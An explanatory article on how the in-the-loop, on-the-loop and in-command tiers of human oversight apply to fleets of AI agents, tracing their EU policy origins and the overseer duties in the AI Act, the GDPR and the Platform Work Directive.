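# Human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command: overseeing fleets of AI agents

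## The three tiers of oversight and what a fleet of agents changes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the practice of having people approve, monitor, limit or stop what an AI system does. European policy documents usually divide it into three tiers. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, usually by approving or rejecting it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide whether, when and how to use it. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a panel of 52 experts that the European Commission set up in 2018, described all three in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

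The tiers are easiest to picture with one system and one person. Many organisations now have one person and dozens of systems.

### Agents and fleets

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which produce a single output for each query. For example, an agent in a manufacturer's accounts office might open the mailbox, read a supplier's invoice, find the matching purchase order, compare quantities and prices, check the supplier's bank details, enter the invoice in the ledger and schedule the payment. In this example, the work takes twelve separate actions.

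Now suppose the company runs forty such agents under one accounts manager. This is an agent fleet, meaning many agents running at once under one person or a small team. Some process invoices, others write to suppliers about missing paperwork, and one, an orchestrator, assigns work to the rest.

Developers commonly design agents to pause and ask their user for approval. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, this blurs the distinction between user and overseer. For example, an accounts manager who wants the invoices paid by Friday is also the person who should catch any the company should not pay.

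### The 2019 definitions

The expert group defined human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", and added that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". It gave no reasons, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) gives the example of a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to correct it in the moment. If the brake had to wait for the driver's consent, it could act too late to prevent a crash.

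In the guidelines, human on the loop means that people can intervene "during the design cycle" and monitor how the system runs. Human in command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. The group's examples include deciding against using the system, setting how much discretion people keep while it runs, and making sure that someone can override its decisions.

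The 2019 definitions place the override under "in command". Their on-the-loop definition mentions intervention only in the design cycle, although most later writers treat the power to step in and stop a running system as the core of being on the loop. A rule that copied only the on-the-loop definition would require monitoring without plainly requiring that the person watching be able to stop anything.

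The group also said that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. Its guidelines are voluntary and don't specify how much more. Europe's binding duty of human oversight came later, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act.

### From the draft to the checklist

That last principle changed between the first version of the guidelines and the final one in a way that matters for fleets. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation on 18 December 2018, listed ten requirements. The fourth, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", named none of the three tiers. It called for more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater effect on society, and it held that people who work with an AI system must be free to depart from its recommendations.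 A footnote sorted systems into five levels of autonomy, from programs that only respond to a stimulus to machines that have to understand the rules and conventions around them. The draft held that systems with more autonomy need more testing and governance.

The draft received more than 500 comments, according to a copy of the Commission's announcement kept by TALP (2019), a research centre in Barcelona. The group delivered its revised text in March 2019 (European Commission, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, 2019) and published it on 8 April. The revised text had seven requirements instead of ten. The first was now "human agency and oversight", which included the three tiers. One of these was "human in command", a phrase that the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, had used in a 2017 opinion.

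The final version of the testing principle bases the amount of testing on how much oversight people can exercise, while the draft based it on how autonomous the machine is. An invoice agent in the accounts office is as autonomous when its manager supervises forty agents as when she supervises one, so the draft would not have called for extra testing as the fleet grew. The final version does call for it, because the manager has less oversight of each agent as the company adds more.

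The AI HLEG's checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, followed on 17 July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders. The group shortened the trial version and, according to its web edition, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, separated legal obligations from recommendations. Five of ALTAI's numbered questions deal with human oversight. An organisation has to state which of the three tiers apply to its system, and it may tick more than one. It then answers whether the people concerned have had specific training in oversight, whether it can detect and respond to harmful effects, whether there is a stop button or a safe way to abort an operation, and whether it has taken extra measures for a self-learning or autonomous system. The 2018 draft's questions on autonomy already included the stop button but not training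 for overseers.

None of the five covers how many systems one person oversees. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an early trial of ALTAI on a driver-assistance system, found that several questions did not fit because a driver deals with the whole car and should not have to handle separate messages from tens of subsystems. The manager of a fleet of agents is in much the same position, but may have no dashboard that brings the agents' messages together.

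### Where the loop came from

The loop is a control loop, in which a machine observes the state of something, selects an action, carries it out and observes again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the term in close to this engineering sense. When a person is in the loop, the machine needs their approval for every action, which suits slow, separate decisions such as planning a trajectory. When the person is on the loop, the machine acts independently while they receive status updates and give guidance. When the person is out of the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions, which may be appropriate where regular contact with an operator is impossible.

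Engineers had studied such arrangements long before, in remotely operated undersea machines and in airliner cockpits; *Humanwashing* (2026) cites work on both. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's well-known scale of automation (2000) ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. The move from level 5 to level 6 is one step among several on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change of kind. If the person does nothing, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Asking what a system does if the human does nothing is therefore a useful test of a label in a product brochure or a draft regulation.

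The debate over autonomous weapons gave the three phrases more precise definitions. According to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and use force only on a human command, a human on the loop can override the weapon, and a weapon with the human out of the loop selects targets and uses force without any human input. Mitchell and colleagues see three traditions meeting in today's agents. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's action can now fill all three roles at once.

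"Out of the loop" also has an older meaning, which a drafter should keep separate from the military one. In aviation research, it describes an operator who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing, because they monitor it instead of doing the work themselves. In the weapons literature, the phrase describes the system's design rather than the operator's state. An accounts manager with a stop button and forty scrolling activity logs may therefore be on the loop by design but out of it in the aviation sense.

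The definitions have kept changing. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) replaces "every decision cycle" with every stage of the AI lifecycle, a far weaker requirement because a system makes many decisions within a single stage. In a response submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Shankar quotes the board's usage, in which on-the-loop intervention happens when the AI's output has a low confidence score. Shankar objects that the overseer then depends on the overseen system to raise the alarm. That objection seems right to the extent that the score is the only trigger, because a confidently wrong agent would never alert anyone. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) replace the human in command with a human "over the loop", who sets objectives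 and reviews aggregate performance. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop oversight by timing, into watching live, reviewing afterwards and setting constraints in advance. The European trio is also still in use, for instance on datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal. A rule that uses any of these terms without defining it therefore lets whoever has to comply choose the meaning.

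### In command is a decision about use

In the loop and on the loop both describe what a person can do about the system's individual decisions. Being in command means deciding whether the organisation uses the system at all, for which work, and under what conditions. This difference makes the third rung misleading when people draw the tiers as a ladder, with the human a rung further from the machine each time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) treats being in command as a higher-level perspective in which people determine what the AI does in broad terms. An example in the 2019 text also supports the distinction. It describes being in command as including setting how much discretion people keep during use, and someone who sets that level is choosing between the other two tiers or mixing them.

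One task from the accounts office shows the difference. The company receives an emailed request, apparently from a long-standing supplier, to pay an €18,000 invoice into a new bank account. The request may be genuine or fraudulent.

With the manager in the loop, the agent prepares the change of bank details and stops. The manager phones the supplier on a number from the company's own records, then approves or rejects the change. If she is at lunch, the invoice is delayed.

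With the manager on the loop, the agent changes the details, schedules the payment for the four o'clock run and shows the change on her screen. She can cancel it until four. If she is away from her screen until then, the payment goes out without her having checked it.

The finance director, who is in command, does not need to see this invoice. Months earlier, the director decided that agents may pay suppliers, that the manager must approve every change of bank details, and that the manager only monitors everything else. After a fraud, the director might take the agents off supplier payments altogether. The director and the manager cover all three tiers of oversight for this one process.

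The Dutch "wider loop" approach is a military version of relying on command alone. It holds that commanders exercise meaningful control over a weapon when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, class this as overly permissive. Baum and Laux offer a condition that would help to distinguish real command from an initial sign-off. Constraints set in advance count as oversight of a running system only if the person who set them can inspect how it behaves and revise them; a choice that nobody can revisit is just design. By that standard, the finance director is in command if she receives reports and can change the rules next week, but not if she signed a purchase contract and moved on.

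### What a fleet changes

Companies usually plan to loosen oversight gradually. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all participants described human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system first and then "incrementally release the human". With a fleet, the number of actions can make individual approval impractical before anyone has collected the evidence that would justify giving it up.

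If each of the forty agents handles ten invoices an hour and each invoice takes twelve actions, the fleet takes 4,800 actions an hour, or eighty a minute. If the manager approves whole invoices instead of single actions, she still gets one every nine seconds, which is certainly faster than she can competently review them. Darapaneni and colleagues call approving every action of a long-running agent impossible by construction.

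Volume also changes how a manager monitors agents. She can follow what one agent does, but with forty she follows totals and averages, like the safety operator in one of Baum and Laux's examples, who watches aggregate metrics and camera feeds for a fleet of warehouse robots. Aggregates can show that error rates have doubled since Tuesday, but they will not reveal one altered bank account among several thousand correct entries.

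Speed is a separate problem because more staff would not solve it. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. Oversight depends, however, on how much time remains before an action takes effect. If an agent schedules a payment at 10 a.m. for a 4 p.m. run, a person can correct it until then. Baum and Laux treat such a delayed release as equivalent to live monitoring because the person can still change the outcome. An organisation can build such delays into payments, but it cannot delay an email that has already been sent with a customer's data in it. For actions like that, Baum and Laux expect that limits set in advance may still work where monitoring and correction fail. They base this on the structure of the problem and have yet to develop the argument fully.

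Delegation is the change that the 2019 vocabulary describes least well. When an orchestrator splits a job among other agents, "the system's decision" no longer refers to one thing. Baum and Laux note that whether a person is in or on the loop depends on which process is meant. For example, a driver may have to confirm each lane change while the car picks its own route. Similarly, a manager who approves the orchestrator's plan for the morning is in the loop for the plan, but at best on the loop for the hundreds of actions below it. A vendor could truthfully call the whole arrangement "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who assumed an agent would do what its plan said. If overseers make the same assumption, approving the plan also protects less than it seems to.

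Information also gets lost between agents. Mitchell and colleagues note that multi-agent systems can fail when one agent doesn't pass on information another needs, or when an agent doesn't ask for information it needs. In the accounts office, the agent that reads the mail might detect that the supplier's new bank details came from an unfamiliar address, but pass on only the details. The payment agent then asks the manager for approval and shows her a known supplier, a matching purchase order and the right amount. She is in the loop and reads the request carefully, but she approves it without knowing about the unfamiliar address.

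## Where the human-in-command principle came from

The phrase "human in command" entered EU policy nearly two years before the expert group defined it. It came from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), through which employers, trade unions and civil society groups advise the EU's lawmakers. The committee decided in September 2016 to write an opinion on AI on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Workers' Group, led the drafting as rapporteur. The EESC adopted the opinion, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

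Members voted to recommend an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". In the EESC's announcement, Muller argued that, beyond technical control, people should also be in command of "if, when and how" they use AI and which tasks they transfer to it. She said it is up to people to decide whether they want AI to perform certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions.

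The opinion uses the phrase in two very different settings. One is the passage on superintelligence, just after a mention of experts who want a kill switch for a system that escapes control. The other is the discussion of working life, where the committee wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work alongside, so that they would keep enough autonomy and control and still enjoy their jobs.

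Those were two of the eleven areas in which the committee saw challenges for society, along with ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, education, inequality, law, democracy and warfare. Members thought talk of superintelligence was overshadowing the debate about systems already in use, some of which were allocating work with no human involvement. Under transparency, they wanted someone to settle which decisions people may hand over to AI and when a person should step in. This is the closest the adopted text comes to Muller's "if, when and how".

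### Robots as legal persons

The committee also had to take a position on whether a robot could be a legal person. Earlier in 2017, following its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament had proposed exploring an "electronic personality" that would make robots liable for damage they cause. COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops' conferences, warned against the idea. On the day of the EESC vote, Perlongo expected members to clash over electronic personality (*Livestream*, 2017).

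The committee rejected legal personality for AI in any form, mainly because of incentives. Producers are careful because they have to pay when their product causes harm, and much of that pressure would disappear if the robot were liable instead. In the accounts office, the company that sold the invoice agent could blame the agent when €18,000 went to a fraudster. The committee also rejected the comparison with limited companies, arguing that a natural person always bears final responsibility for a company. That argument is weaker, since limited liability exists to protect owners from a company's debts.

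Muller took the same view of criminal law, linking human command to accountability. She told Agence Europe, in *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, that machines could not be criminally liable because "there will always be a natural person to pursue".

### Three claims in one phrase

Muller's formulation and the opinion behind it bundle together three claims that put duties on different people.

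Technical control means people can stop, correct or override a machine. The accounts manager has it if she can cancel a payment before the four o'clock run. Choice about adoption means people decide whether to hand a task to AI, as the finance director did with supplier payments. Workers' say over how work is organised means that the manager and her colleagues can influence the director's decision and how it affects their jobs.

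A company can satisfy one of these claims and ignore the rest. It might install a good stop button and have its board debate the purchase for months, then give the manager forty agents without consulting her. The overseer is a worker too, and with a fleet, her lack of say is also a safety problem. The number of agents she has to watch largely determines whether she will notice in time that she should press the button.

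Muller's wording also leaves open who "people" are. They could be voters, employers or staff, and much of the later disagreement is about which.

### From opinions to a collective agreement

The committee's next opinion, in 2018, was on AI and jobs. Its rapporteur, Franca Salis-Madinier, later drafted the 2019 and 2025 opinions. In the 2018 opinion, EESC members asked employers to apply the existing rules on informing and consulting workers when they introduce AI. They also wanted the Commission's forthcoming ethical guidelines to set limits on how workers and intelligent machines interact. Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI* (2018) reported that the aim was to keep people from becoming subordinate to machines. In January 2019, while the expert group was revising its draft, the EESC said in a position paper that a human-in-command approach "should be guaranteed".

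Unions took up the phrase as a slogan. IndustriAll Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is subtitled "Humans must stay in command". UNI Europa (2019), a federation of service workers' unions, explained "humans-in-command" as humans remaining in control of all technology, and thought workers' representatives should help decide how developers design AI systems. Before the Commission's 2020 white paper, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) set out its demands under the heading *AI - Humans must be in command*.

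The committee responded to the guidelines in *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), which it adopted on 30 October by 198 votes to 1. The opinion does not use the words "in command", but its demands are more specific than those of 2017. People must remain free to decide differently from the system. Workers need training in how to stop a machine in an emergency, which the committee called the "emergency brake principle". Employers should consult staff before introducing a system that changes how they organise, supervise or evaluate work. The committee added that oversight may not be enough to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, so the law should assign responsibility to a person or an organisation.

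Meanwhile, employers and unions negotiated their own text from June 2019 to March 2020, according to ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022). The European Social Partners (2020), meaning ETUC and three employers' organisations, published the agreement that June. It replaced "human in command" with the narrower "human in control", without defining the new term or explaining the change.

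The agreement includes workers in the discussion but leaves the decision to the employer. Management and workers' representatives are supposed to go through five stages together, from exploring a technology to evaluating its effects, but any reorganisation has to respect "employers' prerogatives in terms of work organisation". If AI helped to assess, promote or dismiss an employee, that employee can ask for human intervention or contest the decision. The signatories also recommended a risk assessment before deployment that covers confirmation bias and cognitive fatigue, and few early texts come closer to the problem of a manager who has to approve hundreds of invoices in a morning.

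The agreement lists both the right to contest a decision and the risk assessment only as "measures to be considered". It gave the signatories' national members three years to implement it through their own procedures and set no penalty for those that did nothing.

### What survived

Muller was a member of the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, so she could have brought the phrase into them directly. The group's definition kept technical control, meaning the ability to override a system, and choice about adoption, meaning the decision when and how to use a system or whether to use it at all. It left out workers' say, which the committee had treated as part of being in command. The guidelines mention informing, consulting and involving workers elsewhere, as good practice and an example of how an organisation might let stakeholders participate.

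EU law is narrower again. The AI Act requires technical control of high-risk systems, but it only partly covers the choice of whether to adopt AI. It bans a few uses outright, including most emotion recognition at work, and it requires that an overseer be able to decide against using a high-risk system in a particular situation. Employers still decide whether to introduce a lawful system. They must inform staff before using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not oblige them to negotiate. The Platform Work Directive goes further, with rules on consultation as well as oversight, but it applies only to platform work, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*.

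The legal basis of the AI Act helps to explain the gap. The Commission proposed the Act under Article 114 of the EU treaty, which covers the internal market. ETUC (2022) objected that this article excludes rules on workers' rights and interests. It also objected that the draft gave transparency rights to a system's users, who in a workplace are the employers. It called for a separate directive under Article 153, which allows the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions.

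### A principle that both sides claim

The committee was nearly unanimous in 2017, but by January 2025 it was divided. It adopted a new opinion, *Pro-worker AI*, by 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions, according to the EESC's account of the debate. In it, the committee insisted that new or adapted legislation should close gaps in workers' protection and keep humans in control "in all human-machine interactions".

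The Employers' Group had proposed a counter-opinion to replace the whole of *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025). The group also endorsed the human-in-command principle and held that employers must always follow it. But it drew the opposite conclusion, that a new law is unnecessary because EU legislation on AI already follows the principle, and that such a law would undermine the Commission's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%. The counter-opinion lost by 112 votes to 136, according to *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, a release from BIA, a Bulgarian employers' association.

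Both sides can cite the principle, one for a new law and the other against, which is good evidence for the objection that the principle is too vague to enforce. A labour inspector could hardly use it to find a company at fault. Even ETUC, which had campaigned under the phrase, conceded in 2022 that the principle "has to be defined".

ETUC replied with a resolution that supplied the missing content. It would prohibit fully automated decisions that affect someone's employment. A person would have to make these decisions using criteria agreed with the union or workers' representatives, and could not simply refer to the software's result. The employer would have to protect decision-makers who depart from the system's recommendation and give overseers training and real authority. It would also need procedures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is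 wrong. Workers' representatives could review the system regularly, demand restrictions on it, and hire outside experts at the employer's expense.

An inspector could check most of that list. Muller had also once proposed a test. According to Agence Europe, she wanted people to take high-risk decisions themselves, perhaps with a machine's help, and to let a machine decide only where a human could explain the reasons for its decision. In the accounts office, someone would have to be able to explain why an agent changed a supplier's bank details.

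The defence works, but once a law contains these rights, inspectors enforce them, and the words "human in command" add little. A drafter who wants the principle to bind anyone should therefore state which of the three claims they mean, who holds the right and who owes the duty.

### What unions and Parliament are asking for now

Since 2025, most of the demands have concerned how much say workers have. In its March 2025 resolution *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit*, ETUC sought to oblige employers to involve unions in decisions about AI at work, with the possibility of a negotiated solution. The same month, a Commission study found that existing law addresses some of the risks of algorithmic management (the use of automated systems to monitor, assess or direct workers) but leaves others unaddressed. In a draft that followed in June, Parliament's employment committee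 called for a directive. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management* describes both the study and the draft.

The full Parliament was more cautious. On 17 December 2025 it adopted *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution that cites both the EESC's 2025 opinion and the 2020 agreement. Members wanted employers to inform and involve workers when deploying such systems, and to give workers time to get used to them. They also wanted the people who oversee the systems day to day to be trained. They cited a survey in which only 18% of people in work had received a detailed explanation of the digital technologies their employer uses.

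Parliament's summary records a vote of 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, and still says the Commission should present a proposal after an impact assessment. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that opposition led by the centre-right had removed the call for a legislative initiative, leaving it unclear whether Parliament wanted binding rules. The Commission discussed the resolution on 10 March 2026 and made no specific commitments. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* called the reply "real doublespeak". Later that month, the EESC (2026) adopted another opinion on AI and algorithmic management, with a roadmap for strengthening workers' rights.

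Involving workers early has become a separate demand. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, calls for workers to have a say before an employer introduces new technology. The labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation is too weak if it comes shortly before installation, and want collective bargaining to cover a system's design as well as its introduction. They also want independent human review, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and employer responsibility for software bought from vendors. In support, they cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The experiment covered only three German firms, so it shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is usual.

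These demands are directed at the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law on working conditions. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped it would be adopted in early December 2026 with a chapter on algorithmic management. The Commission had not yet published it on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters, according to EFBWW, the European builders' and woodworkers' union federation. Their demands that day were about subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections.

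## Reading the duty: what EU law asks of human overseers

Most of what EU law requires of overseers currently comes from three laws. The AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, and the Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as food couriers. A Quality Jobs Act might one day give workers more say over AI.

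Suppose a supermarket chain has forty agents screening job applicants under one supervisor. Some agents copy CVs into a database, others score each applicant against the job description, and an orchestrator ranks the scores. Hiring managers see the top twenty candidates for each post. Everyone else gets a rejection email, but the supervisor can stop or reverse the rejection.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

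Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. Roughly, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is intended for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. The European Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks the July 2026 amendments, shows none in Article 14.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider (the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name) to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively".

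Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This applies to normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as risk management. Oversight is therefore a last layer of protection, and a provider should not count on it to make up for a poor system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further. According to its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), an institution should not put into production a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

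Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, describes one built-in measure, which In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises as constraints that the system cannot override.

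Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and each item on it is something the overseer must be able to do. The company that sold the screening agents complies if the supervisor can reverse a rejection, even if she never does.

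Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most damage.

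Paragraph 5 is also the only part of Article 14 that requires a person to confirm each result. A face match therefore has no consequences until someone confirms it, but a rejection email goes out even if nobody reviews it.

### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The supermarket chain must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

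Police forces that search recorded footage for a suspect must also get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, either in advance or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on the match alone. The authorisation covers a use of the system, so it is closer to being in command than to confirming each result.

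| Provision | What it requires | Closest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a)–(c) | The overseer can understand, monitor and interpret the system | On the loop |
| Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer can decline to use the system, or override or reverse its output | On the loop, with an element of command |
| Article 14(4)(e) | The overseer can stop the system safely | On the loop |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm each biometric identification | In the loop |
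| Article 26(2) | The deployer appoints competent overseers and supports them | Any |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system and suspends it if it presents a risk | On the loop and in command |
| Article 26(10) | An authority approves certain police searches | In command |

Most of the Act's oversight duties are thus compatible with a fleet that acts without waiting for anyone.

### When the duties start

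These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

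Some systems will have longer to comply. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date, until someone significantly changes their design. The European Parliament and Council clarified in the omnibus that if one unit qualifies, later units of the same type and model do too. Under that wording, a company could start with four screening agents before the cut-off and run forty afterwards without triggering Article 14, as long as the design stayed the same. Regulators will probably have to decide whether adding an orchestrator counts as a significant change. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

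The omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it. Article 26 still requires that overseers of high-risk systems be trained.

### Which fleets are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only which systems count as high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

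A high-risk AI system is still high-risk when a human oversees it. In the European Commission's view, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. One example it gives is a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters who can ignore the ranking. The tool is still high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

A provider can exempt an Annex III system whose role is minor. The system might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from past decision patterns, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, but has to document and register it. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

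An agent that only copies CVs into a database might qualify for an exemption if it worked alone. But if agents work together and their combined purpose is high-risk, the Commission would assess them as a single system, so the supermarket chain could not exempt its copying agents one at a time. A component can be exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the assessment of individual cases. This closes a loophole, because developers can divide almost any agent's work into steps that look procedural.

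Paying suppliers is not an Annex III purpose, so Article 14 would not apply to the forty invoice agents in the accounts office from earlier sections, even though one of them could send €18,000 to a fraudster. An agent that assessed the creditworthiness of the company's corporate suppliers would normally fall outside Annex III too, because the relevant entry covers only natural persons. Article 14 would apply if the company also intended the invoice agents to evaluate the performance of its accounts staff.

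General-purpose agents are harder to classify. If a provider markets an agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed the agent screening CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules that could cover chatbots and agentic systems. Deployers can become providers too. If a supermarket chain takes a general-purpose agent that is not classed as high-risk and configures it to screen job applicants, the chain may itself become the provider and owe the design duties in Article 14 as well.

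### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR already applies, and for individual decisions it is stricter. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

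In *SCHUFA* (Case C-634/21), which the Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, a lender had refused a woman a loan after Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

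The supermarket chain's supervisor can monitor the fleet, reverse rejections and press a stop button, which may well be enough for Article 14. Under the GDPR, though, a rejection that nobody considered before it went out is a solely automated decision, even if the supervisor could have stopped it. Having the supervisor approve rejections in batches of three hundred wouldn't help much either. The EU's data protection authorities, in guidelines revised in 2018, ruled out a "token gesture" and required the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

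The applicants who reach a hiring manager may be affected too. If managers almost always interview candidates in ranked order, a court could find that they draw strongly on the ranking. This would extend *SCHUFA*, which was about credit, but the ruling's reasoning doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to lending.

The chain has a possible defence. Under the same guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need fully automated means to reach a shortlist, because the step is necessary before entering into a contract. The employer would still have to have a person review the case of any applicant who asked. The reviewers' workload would then depend on how many applicants ask for a review rather than how many the agents reject. In November 2025 the Commission proposed widening the contract exception so that it could apply even where a person could have made the decision.

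In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations take cues from the GDPR when they plan oversight under the AI Act. That is sensible as long as they don't confuse whether someone can control the system, which the AI Act covers, with whether a person took part in the decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

### Platform work: periodic evaluation and individual review

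The Platform Work Directive (2024) combines these approaches. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Article 10 deals with the system as a whole. A platform must evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how decisions its automated systems take or support affect the people who work through it. It needs enough staff to do this effectively. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed people's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

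The directive also protects individual workers. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of automated decisions and request a review of the more serious ones. The platform must reply to a review request in writing within two weeks. A delivery company could therefore let agents assign thousands of orders an hour and evaluate the pattern of assignments later, but a human would have to make any decision to dismiss a courier.

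This is the most useful of the three models for anyone drafting a duty for agent fleets. It keeps the number of human decisions manageable by requiring them only where the harm to an individual is serious, and it relies on evaluation to catch problems that can't be seen in any single case.

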